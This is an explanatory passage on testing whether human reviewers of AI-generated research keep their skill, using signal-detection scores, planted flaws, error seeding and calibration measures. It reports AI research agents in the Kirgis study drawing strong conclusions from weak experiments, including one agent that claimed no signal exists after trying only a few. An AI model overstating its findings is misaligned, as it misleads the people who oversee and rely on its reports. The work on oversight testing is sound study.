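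The ROC curve also provides a check on d', whose formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Flawed work may vary more than sound work, because some flaws are glaring and others subtle. Suppose that the bell curve for flawed work is 1.5 times as wide as the one for sound work, and that their centres are two of the narrower curve's standard deviations apart. A strict reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would have a d' of 1.76. After becoming more willing to flag work and raising that rate to 30 percent, the same reviewer would have a d' of 1.51, even though their skill had not changed. Gan and Gan recommend an index that allows for unequal widths when the ROC curve shows this problem.

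Very short tests also make it more likely that a reviewer will make no false alarms, in which case z(0) is infinite and d' has no usable value. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of mental imagery, applied the common remedy of adding half a case to the empty count. But a perfect record on 100 clean cases then yields a d' about 0.9 higher than a perfect record on 10, so a company should not compare scores from tests of different lengths.

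### Comparing scores from different years

In 1986, reading scores in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American schoolchildren, appeared to fall substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds but improved slightly among 13-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). Officials delayed publication and tested pupils again in 1988 to find out whether the fall was real.

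*‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that reading had probably declined only slightly and had recovered by 1988. The apparent collapse probably happened mainly because the testers had asked the 1984 questions in a different context. The analysts concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and advised using new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

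A company could test reviewers with a secret set of anchor items, which are experiments that it reuses unchanged every year alongside new ones. Suppose that from one year to the next, reviewers still find 70 percent of the flaws in the anchor items, but the share of new flaws they find falls from 60 to 45 percent. The new flaws are probably harder, or of a kind that the reviewers never learned to find. If the share they find in the anchor items falls too, the reviewers have probably changed.

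Anchors only work if reviewers don't remember them. A reviewer who recalls that one experiment had overlapping data will flag it even if they could no longer find the overlap, and they may tell colleagues. To prevent this, the company can reuse items across people but not give anyone the same item twice. Half of the reviewers get set A first and set B later, and the other half get B first, so any difference in difficulty between the sets largely cancels out. The company would need more sets for later years. It would also have to keep the items and answers from the checker's developers, or the checker's score would rise too.

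Seabrooke and colleagues show why swapping the sets matters. An earlier study of 1,002 Indian participants had found that playing the game Bad News improved people's ability to tell true from fake headlines, but everyone had seen one fixed set of headlines before the game and a different fixed set after it. When 150 people took the test with the sets swapped for half of them, neither their discrimination nor their threshold changed significantly. Among those who saw the headlines in the original order, only the threshold appeared to shift, which suggests that the choice of headlines can produce an apparent effect.

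A company can also estimate each item's difficulty by trying it out on many people beforehand. Finding eight hard-to-find flaws then counts for more than finding eight easy ones, and reviewers' scores can be compared even if they take different tests. With enough such items, a test can adapt to the person taking it, which avoids wasting time on items that are much too easy or too hard. This is valuable when each item takes hours. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* describes adaptive testing in an international survey of 15-year-olds. But organisers of school surveys can try out questions on thousands of pupils, and few companies have more than a few hundred people able to review AI research.

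Anchors also become outdated. A flaw that was typical of AI-written experiments in 2024 may be rare by 2027, and a reviewer who no longer notices it may have learned to look for something more useful. NAEP handles this by running two assessments, one that stays the same to measure long-term trends and one that it updates as teaching changes. According to the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for the tests, the two assessments' trend lines do not quite match even for the same years. A company that gives its reviewers two such tests can expect similar disagreements.

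### Own baseline or fixed standard

A company can compare a reviewer's score with that person's earlier scores or with a level that it requires of everyone. Only the first comparison can reveal a loss of skill, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer is good enough. A reviewer whose score falls from 3.5 to 3.0 may still be the best on the team. One whose score stays at 1.0 for five years has lost no skill but still misses most flaws unless they flag a lot of sound work.

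The company can set a fixed standard based on the error rates it can tolerate. Gan and Gan convert such a target into the required d'. Finding 90 percent of flaws at 5 percent false alarms requires a d' of z(95%) + z(90%), or about 2.93. If the company accepts 20 percent false alarms, the requirement falls to 2.12. The reviewer in the first table, who found 80 percent of flaws at 10 percent false alarms, could meet the easier standard by flagging more readily, with no improvement in skill.

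Testing against the standard may also take fewer cases. A reviewer with a d' of 1.645 is about five standard errors below 2.93, so a single test of 200 cases is enough to show that they fall short. A reviewer whose d' is close to 2.93 is much harder to judge, and with a standard error of 0.25 many adequate reviewers would fail by chance. The company could retest anyone who fails narrowly.

Choosing the level is difficult because neither law nor science provides one. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, find no clear standard for what counts as effective. They warn that without one, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. They also see no settled answer on how often to repeat tests, for example after each update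 to the AI system or each change of staff.

Using both comparisons would be sensible. Reviewers would have to meet the fixed standard to approve work alone, and those whose scores fell from their own baseline would get extra practice while they were still above that standard.

### What the score leaves out

A single d' averages across skills, so it can hide a serious weakness. A reviewer might be excellent at finding leakage but very poor at spotting an unsuitable statistical test. When detection depends on several distinct skills, Gan and Gan treat each skill as a separate detection task with its own requirement. But testing five skills with 200 cases each would take 1,000 cases.

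d' also does not measure whether the reviewer's reasons are correct. Two reviewers who each flag 80 of 100 flawed experiments, and have the same false-alarm rate, get the same d' even if one correctly names the flaw in all 80 and the other in only 55. A company could ask reviewers to write down the flaw and the line of code or the claim where it occurs, then compare this with the answer key. It should report the rate of correctly named flaws separately. If it counted only correctly named flaws as hits, lucky guesses on flawed work would be excluded while every guess on sound work still counted as a false alarm, and the formula would no longer measure the distance between the two curves.

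Severity also doesn't affect d', because a mislabelled chart and a leak that reverses the conclusion each count as one flaw. The test could include a question about how fixing the flaw would change the conclusion. For the classifier tested on leaked conversations, a good answer would be that its real accuracy is lower and that the older method may be better. Reviewers who find the leak but call it minor would then lose marks, and so would reviewers who reject an experiment over a flaw that barely affects the result.

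A missing experiment is harder to test for because there is no faulty line to find. Suppose an AI system reports that a new training method makes a model more honest, but never checks whether the model has just become more likely to refuse questions. Every number in the write-up may be correct. The company could make a test item by taking a complete study and removing the experiment that rules out this explanation. The reviewer would have to say what is missing and why it matters, without being told that anything is missing. But experienced researchers often disagree about which further experiments a study needs, so a reviewer may have good reason to ask for a different one. The company would therefore need experts to judge the answer.

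## What do planted flaws reveal?

A review log doesn't record the flaws a reviewer missed. To measure those misses, testers plant flaws by adding known errors to work they have otherwise verified. Medical journals have tested their reviewers this way since the 1990s, and the reviewers missed most of the errors. Recent tests in AI research have mainly measured AI reviewers, but the method would also work for people.

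### Reviewers at medical journals

Two experiments from 1998 each tested just over 200 medical reviewers. Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68 percent of the reviewers did not realise that the manuscript's results did not support its conclusions. Godlee and colleagues put eight errors into a paper for the BMJ, a British medical journal, and no reviewer found more than five.

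*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a later, larger trial at the BMJ. It had 609 reviewers, about half of those considered. The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, disguised their titles and authors, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. All the reviewers began with the same paper. One group then had a day of training, another received a self-study package, and a third got nothing. The reviewers received the second paper two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

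*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, an unaided detection rate of 29 to 33 percent. They found about one in five minor errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022). They most often noticed a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted this error, compared with less than 40 percent of those who did not. The errors that reviewers tended to miss included those about the context of the study.

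Most reviewers still gave the right verdict. Even in the untrained group, 76 percent recommended rejecting the second paper, although they found only about two of its nine major errors. Reviewers have fewer chances to catch a paper with a single serious flaw. If 30 percent of reviewers notice a typical major error, about 70 percent would miss the error in a paper that has only one.

These scores may understate what the reviewers could do. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. The reviewers also knew the papers were part of a study, which could have made them more careful or less careful.

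But nobody suggests that AI had eroded these reviewers' skill. If a company tested its reviewers for the first time and they found 30 percent of planted flaws, it could not conclude that they had lost skill. Even if their score later fell, AI would not necessarily be the cause, because *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that journal reviewers' performance can decline with time anyway.

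A manager who saw only the untrained group's first two scores might have concluded that its reviewers had lost skill. They found about 2.6 major errors in the first paper and 2.1 in the second, but 2.7 in the third. The second paper's errors may have been harder to find, but the trial cannot confirm this because everyone read the papers in the same order.

Weaker reviewers were more likely to drop out. Those who stopped after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. A company that lets busy reviewers skip its yearly test could therefore see the average score rise even if nobody has improved.

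Individual scores on the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9, according to Houghton. If all the reviewers had been equally good, and finding one error had not affected the chance of finding another, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. So some reviewers were probably better than others, or tried harder. But chance still has a large effect on any one score, so a reviewer who finds four of nine errors one year and two the next may not have changed.

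### The effect of training

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but the benefit didn't last. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors, compared with 3.14 for those who received the self-study package and 2.96 for those who attended the training day. On the third paper, the averages were 2.71, 3.37 and 3.18 respectively, and the differences were no longer significant after adjustment. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, summarised 10 studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

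Even the short-lived gain is hard to interpret. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper. In the self-study group 92 percent did so, and in the training-day group 84 percent. But all three papers in the trial were badly flawed, so rejection was always the right answer, and the training may only have made reviewers readier to criticise.

An Anthropic engineer thought lost skills could come back if needed. This trial suggests that a day's training would not be enough to restore them, although people may relearn an old skill faster than the BMJ's reviewers learned a new one.

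### Building a test for AI research

*Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests giving reviewers test manuscripts to measure how well they identify problems such as missing control experiments and unsuitable statistical tests. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) provide a model for making such manuscripts. To test AI reviewers, they planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning.

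A company adapting their method for people would start by choosing classes of flaw. Zubeldia and colleagues used errors in mathematics, numbers and citations, plus a general class that includes contradictions and unsupported claims. Reviewers of AI experiments also need to find flaws in data and code. Using the classifier that sorts conversations into safe and unsafe, the company could plant flaws like these:

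| Flaw class | Planted flaw | What the reviewer has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | The code no longer removes test conversations from the training data | The classifier has already seen part of the test |
| Wrong statistical test | The analysis treats 2,000 conversations from 50 users as independent | One user's conversations resemble each other, so the result is less certain than it looks |
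| Sign error | A subtraction runs the wrong way round | The reported improvement is really a decline |
| Claim beyond the evidence | The write-up recommends the classifier for all languages after a test in English | No result supports the wider claim |

The company then needs a host, a sound experiment in which to plant the flaw. At least two experts should check it independently and rerun its code, because published work often has errors. On the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, one AI reviewer raised 106 complaints, and the judges found only about three clearly false and the rest either real problems or debatable. If a company used such papers as its clean copies, it would count some correct criticism as false alarms.

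The paper that carries the planted flaws should also be unpublished. Schroter and colleagues report that some of the BMJ's reviewers discovered through literature searches that the test papers came from published articles. Some of these reviewers assumed the papers must be good, while others guessed that someone had tampered with them and looked harder for errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues had an AI system propose each flaw as an edit to the paper's text. Their software accepted the edit only if the original wording occurred exactly once, the replacement differed from it, the citation labels stayed the same and the document still compiled. In one paper, a method 200 times faster had cut a computation from 13 hours to 4 minutes, and the edit changed the 4 minutes to 6. In another, the edit changed 14 galaxies to 140 in the abstract but nowhere else.

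A careful reader can find errors like these without knowing any astrophysics, because the altered number contradicts another one in the same paper. Leakage usually leaves no such contradiction, because the inflated score comes out of the code and appears consistently in the tables, the abstract and the conclusion. To reproduce this, the company should plant the flaw in the code, rerun the experiment and write up the results. Someone who did not make the change should then confirm that the flaw is real and record in the answer key where it is and how it affects the conclusion.

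The next choice is how severe the planted flaws should be. Zubeldia and colleagues graded their errors as subtle, clear or blatant. For example, a subtle citation error slightly misquotes a number from the cited paper, while a blatant one reverses that paper's conclusion. But many of their subtle errors were trivial, such as writing "affect" for "effect". A reviewer who ignores a typo has not lost any skill that matters for this test. A company should therefore grade how hard a flaw is to see separately from how much damage it does. The leak in the classifier experiment was hard to see and reversed the recommendation, so finding flaws of that kind should count most.

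The benchmark had four versions of each paper, one unaltered and three with four planted errors each. Across those three, every type of error appeared once at each severity. In a test of human reviewers, one flaw per version would be better, because a reviewer who has found one reason to reject may not look for others. Each reviewer would get only one version.

Whether an experiment reports a success or a failure can also affect how many planted flaws reviewers catch. Emerson and colleagues sent 210 journal reviewers one of two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the version that showed no difference, according to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from EASE, an association of science editors. If a company plants flaws mostly in successful experiments one year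 and in failed ones the next, its reviewers' scores could rise without any gain in skill.

It is easier to mark whether a reviewer found a planted flaw than whether the reviewer's other criticisms are justified. Two people who independently counted the planted errors caught in the BMJ reviews agreed closely, with a coefficient of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Zubeldia and colleagues used AI models as judges, and their votes on whether a review had caught a planted error correlated at 0.90 or more. When the same kind of panel judged whether general complaints about unaltered papers were justified, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. A company should therefore expect its experts to spend most of their marking time on possible false alarms.

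### How AI reviewers scored

Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve AI reviewers. They tested each of three general models with a one-sentence request for a referee report and, separately, with 978 lines of detailed instructions. They also tested Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, with short and with detailed instructions. Skepthical, the team's own system, combines models from three companies, checks calculations with software and always retrieves the cited papers it is checking. The other three were publicly available AI reviewers. The table gives the percentage of planted errors each system found. The first five columns of figures are for machine learning and the last is for astrophysics.

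| AI reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All, machine learning | All, astrophysics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 57.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 81.1 | 61.3 |
| Skepthical | 53.3 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 84.4 | 76.7 | 70.6 |
| Claude Code, detailed | 60.0 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 61.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 57.8 | 84.4 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.5, short | 28.9 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
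| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 26.7 | 57.8 | 62.2 | 57.8 | 51.1 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short | 13.3 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 43.9 | 36.7 |
| Claude Code, short | 15.6 | 42.2 | 24.4 | 55.6 | 34.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short | 0.0 | 4.4 | 11.1 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 11.9 |
| PaperAudit-Bench | 0.0 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | not run | not run | not run | not run | not run | 40.7 |

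Skepthical's lead on astrophysics came partly from citation errors. It found 46.7 percent of them, and no other system found more than 26.7 percent. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers too but never did. Skepthical had no such lead on machine learning, where the models' knowledge of the literature seems better. Most systems found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, but the three strongest still found 57 to 73 percent of the subtle ones.

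Using the same model and tools, Claude Code found 34.4 percent of the machine-learning errors with a short request and 73.3 percent with detailed instructions. The researchers could see why on the astrophysics papers, where it wrote and ran 21 multi-line scripts to check the papers when given detailed instructions, but none when given the short request. Human scores could also depend on instructions, so a company should give reviewers the same ones every year. Adding a checklist, for example, could hide a decline in skill.

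On unaltered papers, most systems had false-positive rates below 10 percent. The main exceptions were the two small open models, PaperAudit-Bench and OpenReviewer-8B, and the three general models with detailed instructions, which ranged from 11.5 to 22.7 percent on machine learning. These rates are the share of a system's complaints that the judges found clearly wrong. They are not enough to calculate d', which requires the share of sound papers that the system wrongly flagged.

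No human reviewers took this test. Zubeldia and colleagues name earlier projects that planted errors in machine-learning papers, including the FLAWS benchmark and a pilot at AAAI-26, an AI conference, but these were also meant to evaluate AI reviewers. GPT-5.5's 81 percent and the BMJ reviewers' 30 percent don't show that companies no longer need human skill, because the tests used different kinds of errors. The BMJ's errors were mostly in how a trial was designed and run, whereas many of the newer ones were inconsistencies in the text. Zubeldia and colleagues also left out missing controls and inadequate experiments because these are harder to score.

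### Estimating how many real flaws got through

Planted flaws can also help a company estimate how many real flaws its reviewers missed. Software testers call this error seeding. Suppose that a company plants 20 flaws in a quarter's experiments, and its reviewers find 12 of them along with 9 real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers found 60 percent of both. There were then 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real flaws, and 6 of them got through. In general:

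real flaws = real flaws found × (flaws planted ÷ planted flaws found)

The result depends heavily on the assumption that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers are only half as likely to find a real flaw, they found 30 percent of the real flaws. That would mean there were 30 real flaws and the reviewers missed 21.

The estimate is also imprecise because only 20 flaws were planted. Finding 12 of them is compatible with a true detection rate of about 39 to 78 percent. Even if planted and real flaws are equally hard to find, that range implies between 12 and 23 real flaws, of which 3 to 14 were missed. The 9 flaws counted as real also need checking. If 3 of them are false alarms, the estimate falls from 15 real flaws to 10.

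Error seeding also helps to explain why a reviewer is rejecting less work. The review log alone doesn't show whether the reviewer has lost skill or the AI system has improved. If the reviewer still finds 8 of 10 planted flaws, the AI system has probably improved, but if they now find only 4, they are probably missing more flaws.

### Planted and natural flaws

The main objection to planting flaws is that they may differ from natural ones. People and AI systems can only plant kinds of flaws they know about. Flaws nobody has thought of are likely to be harder to find, so error seeding will often underestimate the number of flaws. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they planted may not match natural ones.

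Few studies directly compare natural and planted flaws. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which journal reviewers identified only a fifth of the natural reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. The BMJ's reviewers found about three in ten of the planted major errors. This fits the idea that natural flaws are harder to find, but the flaws also differed in type. A reporting deficiency is often a missing detail, which is easier to overlook than a mistake on the page.

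Work on code gives some evidence that practice on planted flaws carries over to natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, partly on bugs that people had inserted. On code with natural errors, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63 percent of cases. This figure measures preference, though, rather than the share of errors found, and people may not transfer what they learn in the same way as a model.

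A high score on planted errors does not guarantee that a reviewer's criticism of ordinary work is reliable. In the newer benchmark, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Code found 71 to 91 percent of the mathematical errors planted in machine-learning papers when given detailed instructions. But when the leading systems criticized the mathematics in unaltered papers from the same field, Skepthical's own mathematics checker judged 67 percent of the complaints wrong. The checker may have made mistakes too.

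The objection matters less when a company only wants to detect a decline. If reviewers have always found natural flaws half as often as planted ones, a fall from 60 to 30 percent on planted flaws suggests a fall from 30 to 15 percent on natural ones. This inference fails if the ratio changes. AI systems may stop making the mistakes that the company plants and start making subtler ones. Reviewers could then keep finding 60 percent of the planted flaws while missing more and more of the natural ones.

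A company can check whether planted flaws test the same skill as natural ones by collecting natural flaws that came to light after a reviewer had approved the work. It would include these in the test in their original form, alongside planted flaws of the same class, and give both to reviewers who had not seen them. If the reviewers who do well on one kind also do well on the other, the planted flaws are probably measuring the right skill. The natural flaws would not be fully typical, because the company only knows about those that someone eventually noticed. As a quicker check, the company could show experienced researchers both kinds and ask which are planted. If they can usually tell, the planted flaws need more work.

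### Removing planted flaws

A planted flaw that nobody removes can become an escaped error. The risk is high at a company where AI agents work far more hours than people, because an agent could build on an approved result before anyone corrects it. The company should plant flaws only in copies, and keep those copies and their results out of the code, data and reports that other people and agents use.

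Someone other than the reviewer should keep a register of every planted flaw, with the original version, the change and the names of everyone who received the flawed copy. Once the reviewer has given a verdict, this person should withdraw that copy, mark the verdict as a test in the review log and search for any use of the flawed result, including in material set aside for training future AI models. A reviewer who found the flaw needs to know at once that it was planted, or they may ask a colleague to fix an experiment that had nothing wrong with it.

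Reviewers who missed the flaw need to know about it too, because they may remember the false result and rely on it later. Telling them also gives them a chance to learn from their mistake.

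## Which questions have known answers, and are reviewers well calibrated on them?

A company can also test reviewers on research questions whose answers it already knows, without planting anything. Experts given such questions have sometimes done no better than chance. They were right more often when they felt sure, but people seem to judge their overall performance poorly, and there is little direct evidence on whether they notice when it declines.

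### Where the answers can come from

A company's own finished but unpublished experiments are probably the most useful source of questions with known answers. The company can remove the results and ask a reviewer to predict them, or have an AI system attempt the same question and ask the reviewer to judge the attempt. Neither the reviewer nor an AI checker can look up the answer. But the original result may be wrong. If the team missed a data leak, for example, a reviewer will lose marks for correctly doubting the result. The reviewer may also have heard from colleagues how the experiment turned out.

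Replications, which repeat a study with new data, give a more independent answer, but that answer depends on what counts as success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) compares thirteen criteria, under which the estimated success rate ranges from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. A company would have to choose its criterion before seeing the reviewers' verdicts.

In machine learning, researchers can often rerun the original code instead. For *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had five people independently try to reproduce 1,463 results from 36 papers at ICML, a machine-learning conference. All the papers had released code. The published number was compatible with the new runs for 70.3 percent of the results and incompatible for 12.5 percent. The five people could not check the rest because files were missing, code was broken, or they lacked computing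 power or access.

A result can reproduce perfectly and still be wrong. The classifier from the first section would score 82.5 percent on every run because the code would leak the same conversations each time. The standard for a match is also loose when results vary between runs. Wang and colleagues accept a published number within about three standard deviations of the average of the five new runs. If those runs average 80 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, anything from about 74 to 86 percent counts as a match.

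Papers that journals have retracted or corrected are another source of questions with known answers. Their main weakness is that papers without a retraction or correction may also be unsound. Horbach and Halffman (2018), in *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications*, surveyed journals that had published 833,172 articles since 2000 and retracted 670, fewer than one in a thousand. They point out that a retraction shows both that something was wrong and that somebody was willing to act on it. A plagiarised paper may contain no scientific error, and a reader may have no way to detect invented data, so a company should use only papers whose retraction or correction notice names an error that a careful reader could have found.

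For code, the company can ask the reviewer whether a program works, then check the answer with hidden tests that neither the reviewer nor the AI system that wrote the program has seen. These tests are quick and inexpensive to run, but they cover only what their author thought to check. For example, a test that counts the conversations in the classifier's test set would find the expected 2,000 and pass the leaky code. Tests can also fail correct code that solves the problem in an unexpected way.

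Formally checked proofs give the most certain answers. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a language that a computer can check step by step. The check guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the paper claims. A theorem about a training method might assume unlimited data, while the paper applies it to a small data set. Most AI research consists of experiments, so a reviewer's score on proofs would be weak evidence of their ability to judge most of the field's work.

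### Unpublished papers and their authors

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on unpublished work, but a company could adapt their method to test reviewers. They took the central questions from two papers that were not yet public but had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing power. An original author then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

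Both authors rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering but drew strong conclusions from weak experiments. One agent tried a few signals that might reveal changed data, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal exists inside the model.

The original papers were not public, so the agents could not have found the results online or memorised them in training. The authors had also spent months on the same questions, so they could recognise a poor approach that a less specialised reader might accept. A company could test a reviewer by giving them the agent's paper without the original and comparing their verdict and reasons with the original author's.

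The author's verdict is still an opinion. Both authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these biases and the lack of a ground truth. A company could reduce the first bias by having people attempt the questions too, and not telling the authors whether a person or the AI system wrote each paper.

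The study is also very small, with five runs on two questions, including two pilots that the researchers judged too weak to send to the authors. Both graded papers were bad, so a reviewer who rejects everything would have agreed with the authors both times. The same problem applies to the AI reviewer that the agents used to check their drafts. It never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, but without any good papers, Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether it recognised quality or rejected everything. A proper test would need many more papers, both good and bad, and grading one in this depth can take an expert days.

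The AI reviews raised many of the same problems the authors did, but they listed the most damaging ones among numerous minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. A company should therefore ask reviewers which flaw matters most, so that a long list of complaints does not earn full marks.

### How well experts predict results

The largest tests of experts concern replications in social science. In the SCORE research programme, people forecast whether published findings would replicate, either by discussing them in structured groups or by trading in a prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the forecast. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* describes forecasts for 3,000 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*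 (2026), the groups were right 76 percent of the time and the markets 78 percent. Researchers tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49 percent, so guessing would be right about half the time.

These figures come from the best-performing of several measures, so they slightly overstate the forecasters' accuracy. They also describe pooled judgements, not how well any one person can forecast. Smaller projects also found that experts know something about which findings will hold up. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, found useful information in forecasts of 103 replications. But after a newer test with 28 replications, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, called the predictions "far from perfect" and said that running the replications was much more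 informative.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested 171 experts individually with BrainBench, a set of 200 questions based on recent abstracts from a neuroscience journal. Each question shows two versions of an abstract, one as published and one with a changed result, such as swapped roles for two brain regions. Both versions are coherent, so the reader has to judge which result is more plausible given the method. The experts chose correctly 63.4 percent of the time, and 15 language models averaged 81.4 percent.

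*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI researchers could tell which of two competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, had done better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, judged a total of 45 pairs from language research, spending an average of nine minutes on each pair. The majority of the five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 percent), which is no better than chance. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 63 percent.

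The best researcher in each topic did better, at 60.0 percent overall. But Wen and colleagues picked them using their scores on the same questions. If all 25 had tossed coins, the best in each group of five would have averaged nearly 70 percent. A specially trained AI system scored 64.4 percent, or 29 of the 45. The human experts were often misled when the more mathematically complex idea failed, a bias that could also affect reviewers of impressive-looking AI work.

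The answer key also contained errors. An AI system had extracted the results from the papers, and in the first round of cross-checking, people found mistakes in 11 percent of the answers they sampled. Often the system had confused whether a high score was good or bad. By the fourth round, the error rate had fallen to 2.5 percent. If 11 percent of a key is wrong, a perfect reviewer will score only 89 percent.

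Such questions are getting easier to collect. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a large set of idea pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. A company could build its own set the same way, although reviewers could look up the answers.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about natural science experiments published after March 2025. Experts correctly answered about 20 percent of the questions in their own specialities, and the AI models scored between 14 and 26 percent. These scores cannot be compared with scores on two-choice questions, because most of the answers had to be a number or an explanation.

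Low scores like these make prediction a poor test for lost skill. If experienced AI researchers already score 49 percent when guessing would give 50, losing their skill would barely change their scores. Before a company relies on a set of questions, it should check that experienced reviewers clearly outscore people with no training.

Predicting a result is also a different skill from checking one. A reviewer of the leaky classifier needs to find the shared conversations, which doesn't require predicting which classifier will win. A better test would be to give reviewers the full write-up and code of experiments that later held up or failed, and ask whether they would rely on each experiment.

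### Calibration and the Brier score

The company can ask reviewers to state, as a percentage, how likely each claim is to be true. If a well-calibrated reviewer gives many claims an 80 percent chance, about 80 percent of them turn out to be true.

The Brier score measures how far such probabilities are from what actually happened:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the stated probability that claim i is true, and oᵢ is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Zero is a perfect score, and higher is worse. Reviewers get the best score on average by stating what they believe. A reviewer who thinks a claim is 70 percent likely to be true can expect to score 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain it is true.

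Suppose that half of the claims in a test are true. Here are four invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | Probabilities stated | How often right | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80% or 20% | 80% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Some skill lost, confidence lowered to match | 60% or 40% | 60% | Yes | 0.24 |
| Some skill lost, confidence unchanged | 80% or 20% | 60% | No | 0.28 |
| No skill left, confidence lowered to match | Always 50% | – | Yes | 0.25 |

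The skilled reviewer's squared error is 0.2², or 0.04, when they favor the correct answer and 0.8², or 0.64, when they favor the wrong one. They are right four times in five, so their average squared error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

The reviewer who always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, because half of the claims are true, but cannot tell true claims from false ones. So a reviewer could lose all their skill and stay perfectly calibrated, as long as their confidence fell with it. A company that tracked only calibration would miss the loss, but the Brier score would rise from 0.16 to 0.25.

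The Brier score alone doesn't show whether a reviewer has lost skill or become overconfident. To find out, the company can split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

The company groups claims by the probability that the reviewer gave them. Calibration error is the average squared gap between that probability and the share of the group that is true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the share in the whole test. Uncertainty depends only on the test, and is 0.25 when half of the claims are true. The score is calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty, so the skilled reviewer scores 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. The reviewer who lost some skill but stayed just as confident scores 0.04 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent, even though this reviewer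 is still right more than half the time.

The share of true claims needs to stay the same from test to test. If 90 percent of claims are true, someone who says 90 percent every time scores 0.09, which looks much better than the skilled reviewer's 0.16 but takes no skill. (The sensitivity index does not have this problem, because it uses separate rates for flawed and sound work.)

The test also needs enough claims. With 40 claims in each of two tests, a rise in Brier score from 0.16 to 0.24 is only about twice its standard error, so it is barely detectable. With one or two claims, the score is almost meaningless. For example, before the agents started work, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators how likely an agent was to produce a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance, and the median answer was 30 percent. Both papers failed, so that forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09, but two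 failures are too few to tell whether 30 percent was a sensible estimate.

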